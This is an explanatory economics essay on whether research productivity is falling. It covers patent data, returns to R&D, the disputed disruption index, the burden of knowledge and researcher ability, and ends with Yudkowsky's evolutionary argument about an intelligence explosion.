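Firms now obtain roughly four times as many patents a year as in the late 1970s, since they spend about three times as much on research and obtain about 1.5 times as many patents per dollar. Growth is no faster, so growth per patent must have fallen by about three-quarters. The link between patents and growth that Fort and colleagues estimated can stay stable even as each patent adds less, because it relates the percentage increase in a firm's patent stock to percentage growth. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to enlarge its stock by 10 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100.

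The same arithmetic applies to the difficulty parameter, β. Suppose a country has 1,000 ideas, and 100 researchers find 50 more each year, adding 5 percent to the stock. Later, the stock has reached 4,000, and 200 researchers find 150 ideas a year. Each researcher now finds 0.75 ideas a year instead of 0.5, a 50 percent increase, as in the patent data. But 150 new ideas add only 3.75 percent to the stock, so percentage growth per researcher has fallen by more than 60 percent, which implies a β of about 0.7 if λ is one.

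If we measure technology by the number of patents, a constant number of patents per researcher implies that β is one, and a rising number per researcher implies only that β is below one. Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate of the national patent stock has risen since 1977, with large swings, which is evidence against a high β. But for β to be zero, the growth rate would have had to rise in proportion to research effort.

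The elasticity of patents to research spending is more closely related to λ, the crowding parameter, because it measures how much a firm gains from doing more research at one time. But it isn't λ for the whole economy, because when two firms race to the same invention, one firm's extra spending may win it a patent that the other would otherwise have obtained. Each firm would see a good return on its research even though the country gained only one invention.

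Patents are also an incomplete count. Firms keep some inventions secret, and if those are the ones that drive growth, they could be getting harder to find while patented ones get easier. The patent office may also have begun granting patents more readily, or firms may have begun patenting more of their inventions. When Fort and colleagues estimate the elasticity, they can remove any such change that affected every firm equally. But β would also affect every firm equally, since all firms draw on the same stock of knowledge, so the adjustment removes the effect they would need to see to measure it.

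Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage gain in productivity, so they could reply to the paper that ideas are getting harder to find if the number of patents grows but each one adds less growth. The remaining disagreement is about whether growth per patent has fallen because each invention is a smaller addition to a larger stock of knowledge, or because something prevents good inventions from having their full effect.

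### Research that makes rivals' products obsolete

Competition between firms could reduce the effect of good inventions. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 to study what firms gain from their own research. In the earliest years, doubling a firm's research spending was associated with 0.7 percent higher TFP at its plants a year later. By 2008–18, the figure was 1.3 percent.

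Firms might spend more on research because they are doing well, which would exaggerate the estimated benefit. To check this, Ando and colleagues used changes in research tax credits to predict each firm's spending, and got almost the same results. They also found a smaller increase when they compared each plant only with itself over time.

An extra dollar of accumulated research brought in about 9 cents of revenue a year in the first period and about 24 cents in the last, assuming research loses 15 percent of its value each year.

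Such high returns are puzzling, because firms should keep expanding their research until extra research earns just enough to cover its cost. Ando and colleagues rule out higher costs as the explanation, since interest rates had fallen, tax treatment had become more generous, and scientists' pay had slipped slightly relative to other workers'. They conclude that research must lose its value faster than before, as rivals replace its products with better ones.

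They also estimated this loss from how much firms cut their own research when rivals in the same industry did more. The rate rose from about 12 percent a year in the first period to about 32 percent in the last, which shortens the time a piece of research takes to lose half its value from a little over five years to less than two. These figures are rough. The margins of error are wide, and the rate dipped to 8 percent in the 1990s before it rose. Firms might also cut their research for other reasons when rivals do more, though Ando and colleagues tested several and found little support for them.

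Research can pay firms better without doing much more for the economy. In a hypothetical example, two firms each sell $50 million of accounting software a year, and one spends $1 million to make its program 2 percent better. If customers rarely switch, $5 million of sales moves to the improved program. If they switch easily, $15 million moves. The firm's extra revenue per research dollar triples from $5 to $15, but all of it comes from the other firm. Customers get a 2 percent improvement on $55 million of software in the first case and $65 million in the second, so their gain rises only from $1.1 million to $1.3 million.

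The rival then spends $1 million on a program 2.5 percent better than the original and wins the customers back. The two firms have now spent $2 million to improve the software by 2.5 percent, but the first $1 million alone had improved it by 2 percent. Both firms earn high returns on their research even though neither product lasts long, but growth per research dollar has fallen.

In a later version of the paper, Ando and colleagues explain that faster obsolescence slows the build-up of useful research within firms and shortens the life of each innovation. They object that the ratio of growth to research effort ignores this loss. If a firm's researchers find as many improvements as before but each one lasts half as long, the ratio can fall even though discovery hasn't become harder.

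They also ask why managers haven't noticed the decline if research productivity is falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, as Bloom and colleagues estimate for private firms. Firms have increased research spending instead of cutting it. Higher spending isn't strong evidence against the decline, because the same improvement is worth more in a larger market. A 1 percent cost saving is worth $1 million to a firm with costs of $100 million and $10 million to one with costs of $1 billion, so the larger firm may be willing to pay several times as much to find it.

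Ando and colleagues measure a plant's output by its inflation-adjusted revenue, so a firm that can charge more may look more productive. Higher estimated returns to research could therefore reflect stronger market positions as well as better inventions. They found that the return to research was about twice as high for the largest firm in an industry as for others, and that research had no clear benefit for firms less than five years old.

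### Markets as the bottleneck

A broader version of this argument holds that laboratories are working well but markets are failing to reward what they produce. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or consider them too risky. Yields would stagnate, and anyone who used them to measure new ideas would wrongly conclude that plant breeders had run out of ideas.

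The essay relies on research into which firms win customers. A country's productivity is an average across its firms, weighted by size. Suppose one firm has a productivity of 150 and 80 percent of the market, and another has a productivity of 100 and the remaining 20 percent. The average is 140. Both firms then become 10 percent more productive, but the first firm's share falls to 50 percent. The average drops to 137.5, even though neither firm ran short of ideas.

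According to an essay in Asterisk, Ryan Decker and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before but less productive firms gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the loss of competition to lagging firms' failure to catch up with the leaders. The essay suggests market power, regulation and poor access to finance as possible causes of this, but reaches no firm conclusion.

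The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank that employs Fort's collaborator Nathan Goldschlag, makes a similar case in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It adds that an ageing population seems to have reduced the number of new firms by slowing the growth of the workforce, and that federal regulation alone can't explain the loss of dynamism. It concludes that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom, because their ideas would face the same obstacles as everyone else's.

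Slow adoption can reduce TFP, and perhaps crop yields, but it can't explain why chips and new drugs took ever more research. The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because the signs of trouble in the patent data are mostly from the 2000s onward, whereas American research had been expanding since the 1930s without making the economy grow faster.

The two accounts of competition are hard to reconcile. Ando and colleagues infer that firms now make each other's products obsolete more quickly, while the research in Asterisk suggests that weaker firms hold on to their markets and laggards rarely catch up. Both could be true if it is mostly market leaders who make other firms' products obsolete, which would fit the higher returns they get from research. But no one has shown that this happened, or how much of the fall in growth per patent it would explain.

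### How the disruption index works

Patent counts measure research as a number of separate inventions. Scientific papers are harder to value this way because most have no price or product, and AI tools are making it easier to write more of them. One alternative is to assess whether a paper changed the direction of later work.

The disruption index does this with citations. Take a paper, the earlier papers in its reference list, and everything that scientists publish in the following five years. Then count three groups of later papers:

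F = papers that cite this paper but none of its references

B = papers that cite both this paper and at least one of its references

R = papers that cite at least one of its references but not this paper

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It rises when later authors cite a paper without the work it built on, since they may be treating the paper as a new starting point. If they also cite the paper's references, the score falls because the paper counts as consolidating existing work.

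Here is how the score comes out for a paper with ten relevant successors, and what happens when the reference list changes:

| Case | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successors cite only the new paper | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Most successors cite it with its references | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Either paper, with its references missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First paper, with a longer reference list | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |

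Missing references produce the largest error. If the database lists none of a paper's references, it can't show that later papers cited them too, so any paper with at least one citation gets the maximum score of 1. Without their references, both papers in the table score 1, although one of them mostly consolidated earlier work.

Longer reference lists have the opposite effect. In the last case, the author has added a few well-known papers to the list, and 30 later papers cite those but not this one. The score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 without any change in the research or in how others used it. If scientists cite more earlier work than they used to, average disruption can fall for that reason alone.

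### The dispute over missing references

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (*Nature*, 2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that average disruption had declined for decades in every major field. Many readers took this as evidence that science was slowing down and that ideas were getting harder to find.

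*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to works with no recorded references. The original calculations included 972,161 papers (about 4 percent of the papers) and 142,362 patents (about 5 percent of the patents) with a score of exactly 1, but a fault in the plotting software omitted them from the charts. Removing them almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents.

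Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for a random sample of works that had a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. Such errors were more common for older works, so they argue that the score fell because databases improved, not because science became less disruptive.

A related bias can affect patents. The database both sides used covers patents granted since 1976. If a calculation leaves out references to anything older, it would drop most of the references in a patent from 1980 but few of those in one from 2010, making early patents look more disruptive than they were.

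Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied by repeating the analysis with their critics' data and methods. After they excluded papers without references, the average paper's disruptiveness still dropped by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, the shift towards citing older papers over the same period was 13 points, and the increase in team size was 28 points.

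Park and colleagues also applied the critics' statistical adjustment to their own data. The predicted score fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines are statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a tiny change would be, so the size matters more. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the difference between an average paper, which scores 0.04, and a Nobel-winning paper, which scores 0.13. This makes the decline look large, but it also suggests that the index is a crude way to recognize great science, since even Nobel-winning papers average far below the maximum score of 1.

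The reply is most convincing on the quality of the critics' data. Holst and colleagues drew their sample from SciSciNet, a free database. Its share of works without references is almost three times that of Web of Science, which the original study used. Park and colleagues found that it included millions of editorials, obituaries and book reviews, along with 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such items fell from 40 to 8 percent of the sample between 1945 and 2010, which could by itself produce the fall in works without references. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

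Park and colleagues therefore have good reason to doubt that the errors in SciSciNet were as common in their own data. But Holst and colleagues had found that the decline in Web of Science also nearly disappeared when they removed the papers with a perfect score of 1. That test is flawed too, because they couldn't see which of those papers lacked references and had to remove them all, including any whose score was correct.

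Holst and colleagues also found almost the same decline in randomly shuffled citation networks, where each paper kept its number of references and citations. This suggests that the decline doesn't depend on who cites whom. Park and colleagues switched to a version of the index without the R group and found a decline only in the real network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after shuffling, hardly any later paper cites both a paper and one of its references, so the score stays close to 1 every year by construction.

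*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026, according to INSEAD, Park's business school. An announcement from VUB (2026), the Brussels university where most of the critics work, gives the published critique's title as *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, which is milder than the title of the 2024 version. In another announcement, VUB maintains that almost the entire decline disappears after correction.

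Park and colleagues also cite nearly 100 studies that found declining disruption, from an inventory they helped compile. Many use similar citation data, so they aren't 100 independent confirmations. Studies that compare the text of documents or track how often new firms displace old ones are more useful, because missing references can't affect them. Disruption has also risen in some young fields, such as AI and fetal surgery, which would be unlikely if the index fell everywhere as databases improved. Some decline in disruption probably did happen, but missing references may have exaggerated it.

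### What less disruption would mean for productivity

Even a well-measured fall in disruption wouldn't show that research productivity had fallen, because the index doesn't include research effort. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers in a year, of which 100 score 0.5 and the rest score zero. The average is 0.05. Later they publish 10,000 in a year, again with 100 that score 0.5 and the rest zero. The average falls tenfold, to 0.005, even though they publish as many disruptive papers a year as before.

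Whether scientists have become less productive in this example depends on where the extra papers came from. If there are ten times as many scientists, each one produces a tenth as many disruptive papers, which would resemble the decline that Bloom and colleagues found for technology. If the same scientists have split the same work into ten times as many papers, they are as productive as before.

Disruption also differs from progress. Chipmakers sustained Moore's law largely by refining existing technology, and papers that refine earlier work tend to score low on disruption. Conversely, a discovery can change a field's direction without ever making the economy more productive.

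High disruption scores can also be misleading. A blog post, *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), describes research on the social sciences by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, which found that a high score seldom marks a breakthrough. More often, an author has renamed an old idea, left out relevant citations, or worked in a subfield that ignores its neighbours. A fall in disruption scores could therefore partly reflect scholars getting better at acknowledging earlier work.

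A lower score also doesn't explain why scientists stay closer to earlier work. The big opportunities in a field may be gone, funders may prefer safe projects, or the burden of knowledge may leave researchers less time to try something new.

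## Evidence on researchers: training, teams, talent and time

To tell whether researchers' own minds are holding them back, we need evidence on the researchers themselves: how long they train, how much of their field they know, how able they are, and how they spend their time. Counts of patents and papers can't show this because they measure only what researchers produce.

### The burden of knowledge

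A laboratory can buy a used microscope, but every researcher has to learn their field from scratch, and people learn at a limited rate. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, built a theory of invention on this difference. As knowledge grows, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower part of their field and rely on colleagues who know the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

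In Jones's model, the rate at which a researcher has ideas depends on the state of technology, the number of others in the same specialism, and the breadth of the researcher's own knowledge. The state of technology can help or hinder, so the model allows for good ideas running out. But research productivity can also fall when they aren't running out. Suppose technology doubles, and the basic knowledge underlying a field doubles with it. Someone who studies for as long as earlier researchers did now covers half as large a share of the field. If that lowers each researcher's rate of ideas by 30 percent, a workforce that used to produce 2 percent growth now produces 1.4 percent. An economist would calculate a β of about 0.5, even though good ideas were as plentiful as before.

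Jones tested the theory on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he looked up 224,152 inventors on a website of public records and found a unique match for 56,281. He measured specialization by how often solo inventors switched technological fields between consecutive patents. To measure the depth of knowledge behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on.

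| Measure | Change over time | In areas of deeper knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | From 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s | Larger teams |
| Age at first patent | Up 0.66 years per decade | At most 0.1 years older |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches field | Down about 6 percent per decade | Lower |

Team size rose in all 36 technological categories that Jones examined, and the chance of switching fields fell in 34 of them. Drug patents had the largest teams, averaging 2.91 inventors, and amusement devices had the smallest, averaging 1.41.

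The last column shows that drug inventors and toy inventors both tend to be about 29 when they get their first patent, although drug inventors should be older if deeper fields take longer to learn. Jones attributes this to how people choose careers. If drug research required ten more years of study without paying any better, people would go into other fields. Fewer inventors would then compete to develop drugs, and the pay of those who remained would rise until the two careers were equally attractive. In his model, inventors in every field therefore choose to study for the same length of time, and those in deep fields cope by specializing more narrowly.

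The explanation is coherent, but Jones designed the model to fit these facts, so the similar ages don't independently confirm it. His method may also have hidden some differences between fields. He counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, to avoid mistaking experienced inventors for new ones, and this pushes every field's average towards 30. He got similar results with other age ranges, though any narrow range has this effect. The inventors he matched also aren't a random sample, as he acknowledges.

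The trends are also small compared with the fall in research productivity. If inventors had started 0.66 years later each decade from 1930 to 2015, a 40-year career would have lost less than six years, or about 14 percent. Growing teams had a larger effect. The typical gap between an inventor's successive patents didn't change, so adding people to each team reduced the number of patents per inventor by about a quarter between 1975 and 1999. At the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, research productivity in the American economy fell by about 70 percent over a period of that length. Narrower knowledge could explain more of the fall if it also makes each invention less valuable, but Jones's data don't measure that.

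Jones offered his theory partly to explain the decline in patents per researcher and per research dollar that earlier studies had found. Fort and colleagues, however, found that patents per research dollar rose, so the decline no longer looks general.

### Teams where equipment matters little

Teams could also have grown because research now needs expensive equipment and the staff to run it. Particle physicists would work in large groups even if each of them knew all of physics. Fields without laboratories are therefore a better test of whether teams have grown because there is more to know.

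In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) studied 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents, and found that the share of teamwork rose in nearly every field. Social scientists, for example, wrote 17.5 percent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000. They also found that papers by teams were cited more than papers by individuals, and that this advantage had been growing.

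This makes equipment an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. Cheap telephone calls and email could still have produced larger teams without any increase in the burden of knowledge. So could pressure to publish, since two people who add each other's names to their papers double their publication counts. Senior professors might also have started hiring juniors to do routine work. *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2026) found little sign of this in economics. Across nearly 500,000 publications and working papers going back to 1886, the mix of junior and senior authors in teams remained stable.

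Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at which they first published in one of these journals rose significantly. Cheap communication and shared credit would not explain this delay. Mathematicians don't wait for experiments either, so the extra years are more likely to reflect the time it takes to learn the subject. But if many more mathematicians now compete for space in the same ten journals, a newcomer may need several more years to get a paper accepted, even if the subject takes no longer to learn.

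How much output a researcher loses by starting late depends on which years of a career are most productive. Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, argues that innovators are productive over a narrowing part of their lives, and that the loss is especially large if raw ability peaks in youth. The evidence on whether ability peaks that early is mixed. Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker (2013), in *Productivity and mobility in academic research*, found that mathematicians' productivity declines only weakly with age. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of a scientist's research falls steadily over a career. This decline is easy to miss because less able scientists tend to stop publishing sooner, which leaves unusually able scientists in the older group. A similar selection effect may be hiding a steeper decline among mathematicians.

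### Less able recruits

If the people who become researchers have changed, training can't fully explain the fall in output per researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the United States had six times as many researchers in 2017 as in 1960, and that their share of the workforce rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, later recruits would be less suited to it on average, and output per researcher would fall even if ideas were no harder to find and training took no longer.

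Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. In their model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to become researchers, based on what they could earn and how much they would like the work. Pay has become more unequal both among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if weaker students had joined the bottom of both groups. Pay also gives evidence about the ability of people who move into or out of research. In a survey that followed graduates from 2010 to 2015, researchers who left for other work had earned about 5 percent less than those who stayed. Graduates who moved into research had earned about 13 percent more than those who stayed out.

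The second comparison suggests that research still attracts abler graduates. But Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. In their model, it fell because college expanded and brought in many students who would not have gone in 1960, though researchers' share of all graduates also shrank, which by itself would have raised their average ability slightly. Because average ability roughly halved, six times as many researchers supplied only about three times as much ability. Dividing by an average wage, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't correct for this loss.

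They consider this decline in average ability temporary. If a country's population doubles and the same share of people become researchers, the researchers' average ability needn't change. It falls only while research takes a growing share of the workforce, and that share can't grow forever. Duplication of work, by contrast, gets worse as the number of researchers rises, even if their share stays the same.

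The distinction changes forecasts substantially. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply a β of 1.8 before correcting for ability. The correction makes the predicted long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high, which implies a β of about 1. In a simple model where the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology would eventually grow by about 1 percent a year instead of 0.6 percent. Ideas still get harder to find after the correction, but about half as steeply.

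In a later version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) extended the period to 2021 and estimated the decline in ability at 52.6 percent. They also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in an American youth survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Among inventors in the first ten years of their careers, those who first obtained a patent in the 1990s received about 13 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was 30 percent for those who started in the 2000s and 43 percent for the 2010s. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded enrolment.

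The test scores are more convincing evidence than the citations. Ekerdt and Wu concede that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap in citations, because someone of equal ability who knows less of the field may produce less influential patents. The size of their main estimate also depends heavily on how much pay gaps widened. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, such as growing differences between employers, the model would overstate the decline in ability. When Ekerdt and Wu allowed immigrants to differ in average ability from people born in the United States, the estimated decline since 1970 shrank from 37.6 to 31.7 percent.

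Software that could do research wouldn't have this problem, because the thousandth copy would be as able as the first. How much this would help depends on how much researchers' ability affects what they achieve.

### What the ablest researchers add

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, measures talent before a research career begins. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed contestants into adulthood and found that those with higher scores later published more mathematics and received more citations. Contestants from poorer countries produced less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores, so some exceptional talent goes unused.

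A correlation between scores and later output doesn't show how much ability matters, because high scorers also get into better universities, where they have better supervisors and colleagues. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* tries to separate the effects of ability and university by studying applicants to MIT's economics doctorate. The admissions committee's rankings predicted applicants' later research success remarkably well. But graduates of the eight leading departments also produced 60 to 75 percent more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American departments. Some of that gap could still reflect talent, since the rankings may not capture everything that departments know about an applicant.

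Motivation affects output even among the most gifted researchers. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, and then the winners' output declined. Since their ability presumably hadn't changed, the decline came from a change in either their incentives or their choice of work.

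Researchers' own estimates of their productivity also vary widely. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a survey of American professors to infer these estimates from what the professors would give up for more funding or time. A professor who expects an extra month of research to yield a great deal should be willing to give up more for it. The estimates are highly skewed, with a few professors far above the rest. These estimates are only beliefs, and some of those professors may be overconfident.

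This evidence supports the view that able researchers produce much more than others, but it is a weaker guide to how fast a whole field would move if everyone in it were that able. If a brilliant mathematician proves a theorem that a colleague would have proved a year later, the first mathematician gets all the credit, even though the field has the theorem only a year sooner. Comparisons among people also can't show what an ability outside the human range would add.

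### Where the time goes

Greater ability or speed helps researchers most with the thinking part of their job, but much of the job is other work. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American research institutions and funding agencies, has surveyed academics with federal grants several times. Respondents estimated that more than 40 percent of their time on those projects went to administrative and related requirements instead of active research. They were relying on memory and had a reason to complain, so the true figure may be lower. Job titles are also a poor guide to how much research people do. Ekerdt and Wu found that in about a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40 percent of workers named research or development as their main activity.

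Unlike administration, waiting would remain even without paperwork. Clinical trials are a good example. A new drug usually goes through small safety trials, then larger ones that test doses and look for signs of benefit, and finally a trial big enough to show whether it works better than a placebo or an existing treatment. Suppose researchers running a final trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks spend six months designing it, a year getting approval and recruiting patients, two years following the patients, and six months analysing the results. If researchers could think instantly, they would save the year of design and analysis, and the trial would take three years instead of four.

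Better thinking could save more than that. If the statisticians need to see 400 heart attacks to tell whether the drug works, and 10,000 patients have them at a rate of 2 percent a year, the follow-up takes two years. If the researchers find a way to select patients whose risk is 4 percent a year, it takes one. But a side effect that takes two years to develop won't show up in a one-year trial, and the drug may work differently in patients at lower risk. A blood test that predicts heart attacks could give an answer within weeks, but long trials would first have to show that drugs which improve the test result also prevent heart attacks.

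Better thinking can also raise the success rate of trials without making them shorter. If a better understanding of biology raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many useful drugs. The share of time that researchers spend thinking is therefore a poor guide to the potential gains from better thinking. It limits how much time they could save by thinking faster, but researchers who think better may also choose experiments that are more worth the wait.

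### Telling scarce ideas from slow learning and poor institutions

Scarcer ideas, a longer climb to the frontier and worse institutions could each explain the fall in research productivity, but they predict different results from adding better researchers:

| Researchers added | If good ideas are scarcer | If people take longer to reach the frontier | If institutions hold research back |
|---|---|---|---|
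| Abler | More ideas, but each advance still makes the next one harder | More ideas, especially if they can master more of a field | Little gain unless they get funding and approval |
| Faster | More ideas for a while, as the easier ones run out sooner | Shorter training and broader knowledge | Longer queues for the same grants and permits |
| Better read | Less duplication, but otherwise little gain | The largest gain, with smaller teams | Little gain |

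National growth figures can't distinguish a growing burden of knowledge from a dwindling supply of ideas, because in Jones's model both slow growth in much the same way. Evidence on individual researchers is more useful. Scarcity alone gives an inventor little reason to specialize or find more partners, so narrower careers and larger teams in deep fields are evidence that the burden of knowledge is real. They don't rule out scarcity, though, and the modest size of the trends suggests that something else is also slowing growth.

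Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, list some institutional problems among the barriers to productive research. Disciplines have become fragmented, which makes it harder to combine ideas from different fields, and research has become slower and more averse to risk. Some scientists also fail to get resources for reasons that seem unrelated to their productivity. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* points out that economists have struggled to work out how much knowledge is lost as a result.

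Bad institutions only explain a decline if they keep getting worse. A funding agency that has always wasted a third of its budget lowers research productivity, but doesn't make it fall each year. The decline also appears in German companies, Japanese manufacturing and American seed breeding, which have different funders and rules, so no single country's grant system can explain all of it. Institutions could still explain part of the decline in particular fields, such as drug development, where demands for larger trials may have contributed. We could test this by comparing similar research under stricter and looser rules.

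A direct test of the burden of knowledge would give researchers more knowledge without changing anything else. AI tools that explain a field on request come close to this, but people may not learn more by using them. Castellacci and colleagues describe two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. Both groups learned equally well on average. Those who had the model write solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

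An AI system that already knew the literature and did the research itself would allow a cleaner test of whether the burden of knowledge is a major constraint. If it is, the system should have its greatest advantage over human researchers in deep fields such as drugs, where inventors need the largest teams, and a smaller one in shallow fields such as amusement devices. If the main problem is that good ideas are scarcer, knowing the literature should help about equally in both. Researchers would have to measure the advantage per experiment, because drug trials would slow the system down however much it knew.

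## Comparisons with biological evolution and earlier speed-ups in human history

Every researcher so far has had roughly the same kind of brain, so the record of human research can't show how much a better one would help. Biological evolution offers an indirect comparison, because it turned an ape's brain into a human one. Economic history offers another, because growth in world output has sped up sharply a few times. People have used both to forecast what would happen if research stopped depending on human minds.

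Yudkowsky (2013) gives the fullest version of the evolutionary argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, and whether such gains build on each other or die out. He illustrates this with the reactor that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second. The pace of self-improvement would likewise depend on both the size of each gain and how long it takes to arrive.

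### Brains that improved without slowing down

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it made hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) far more intelligent within a few million years. Yudkowsky sees no sign that further gains became harder. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

He admits that these are just three names given to fossils, and that nobody knows whether the two steps between them were equally large. He relies instead on brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires, which seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating improvement. Selection for intelligence probably strengthened as hominids competed more with their brains, which could explain any acceleration.

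Steady gains in ability under steady selection would not be enough to imply an intelligence explosion. In the idea production function, constant effort that produces constant gains implies a β of one. If minds with that β improved themselves, and their research effort rose in proportion to their ability, their ability would grow by a constant percentage each year. That growth could be very fast, but an intelligence explosion would require a lower β or research effort that rises faster than ability. Ability also has no natural unit, so the fossil record can't establish the value of β.

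Yudkowsky's next premise is that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, after some five million years of evolution. He attributes most of the difference in ability to better organization. He reasons that size alone can change quickly under strong selection, so evolution would have produced humans much sooner if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough.

A fourfold increase in brain size rules out the claim that human intelligence needed a brain a hundred times larger than an ape's, but not milder versions of the same idea. Suppose each fixed gain in intelligence requires doubling the size of the brain. The fourfold increase fits this rule if the gap between apes and humans is counted as two gains, but not if it is counted as ten, which would require a brain about a thousand times larger.

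### Why a costly brain suggests good returns

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky treats this as an investment. Energy that goes to the brain can't go to the immune system, so if a little more immunity would help survival more than a little more thinking, selection will favour animals that shift energy from thinking to immunity. At a rough balance, the last unit of energy brings the same benefit in both places.

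Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy. Selection would favour a smaller brain if extra thinking were nearly worthless, since the body could use the saved energy elsewhere, but a larger one if extra thinking were still valuable. Economists call the second effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Hominid brains became better organized and also grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to thinking were not collapsing.

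The argument establishes only a direction. In a post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky presents the growth of the brain as evidence of its value to survival, and warns against inferring from it how intelligence scales with brain size. A richer diet could also have enlarged the brain by making energy easier to obtain, even if thinking had become no more useful. The growth may also have ended, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky concedes that the returns could have levelled off in recent evolutionary history.

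### When survival is a poor measure of thinking

A larger brain leads to more offspring only if it improves thinking and better thinking improves reproduction. Better thinkers don't always have more children; Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had one. Selection responds only to the combined effect, whereas a forecast of research needs only the effect of brain size on thinking.

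He tries to limit the problem using population genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 × ln(N) / s generations to do so, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, or 17,500 years if a generation lasts 20 years. A mutation with an advantage a thousand times smaller would take 17.5 million years, longer than hominids have existed, and would almost certainly disappear first. So the mutations that improved hominid brains must have kept giving their carriers sizeable advantages.

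Those were advantages in reproduction, however. If people compete for mates or status, someone slightly cleverer than the neighbours may have many more children, even if the extra cleverness would barely help with a scientific problem. Successive improvements in thinking could then have become smaller while their reproductive rewards stayed large. Yudkowsky accepts that this weakens his inference, but thinks only a strained reading of the evidence would show diminishing returns in the hominid record. The gap between humans and chimpanzees does look too large to have come from a long series of trivial improvements, though how much of it comes from individual brains is a separate question.

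### Thinking faster and adding more people

Evolution could only change brains slowly, within the limits of living cells. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that thought could physically run about a million times faster without exotic hardware. A mind at that speed would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and experience as much time as separates Socrates from Alan Turing in under 21 hours.

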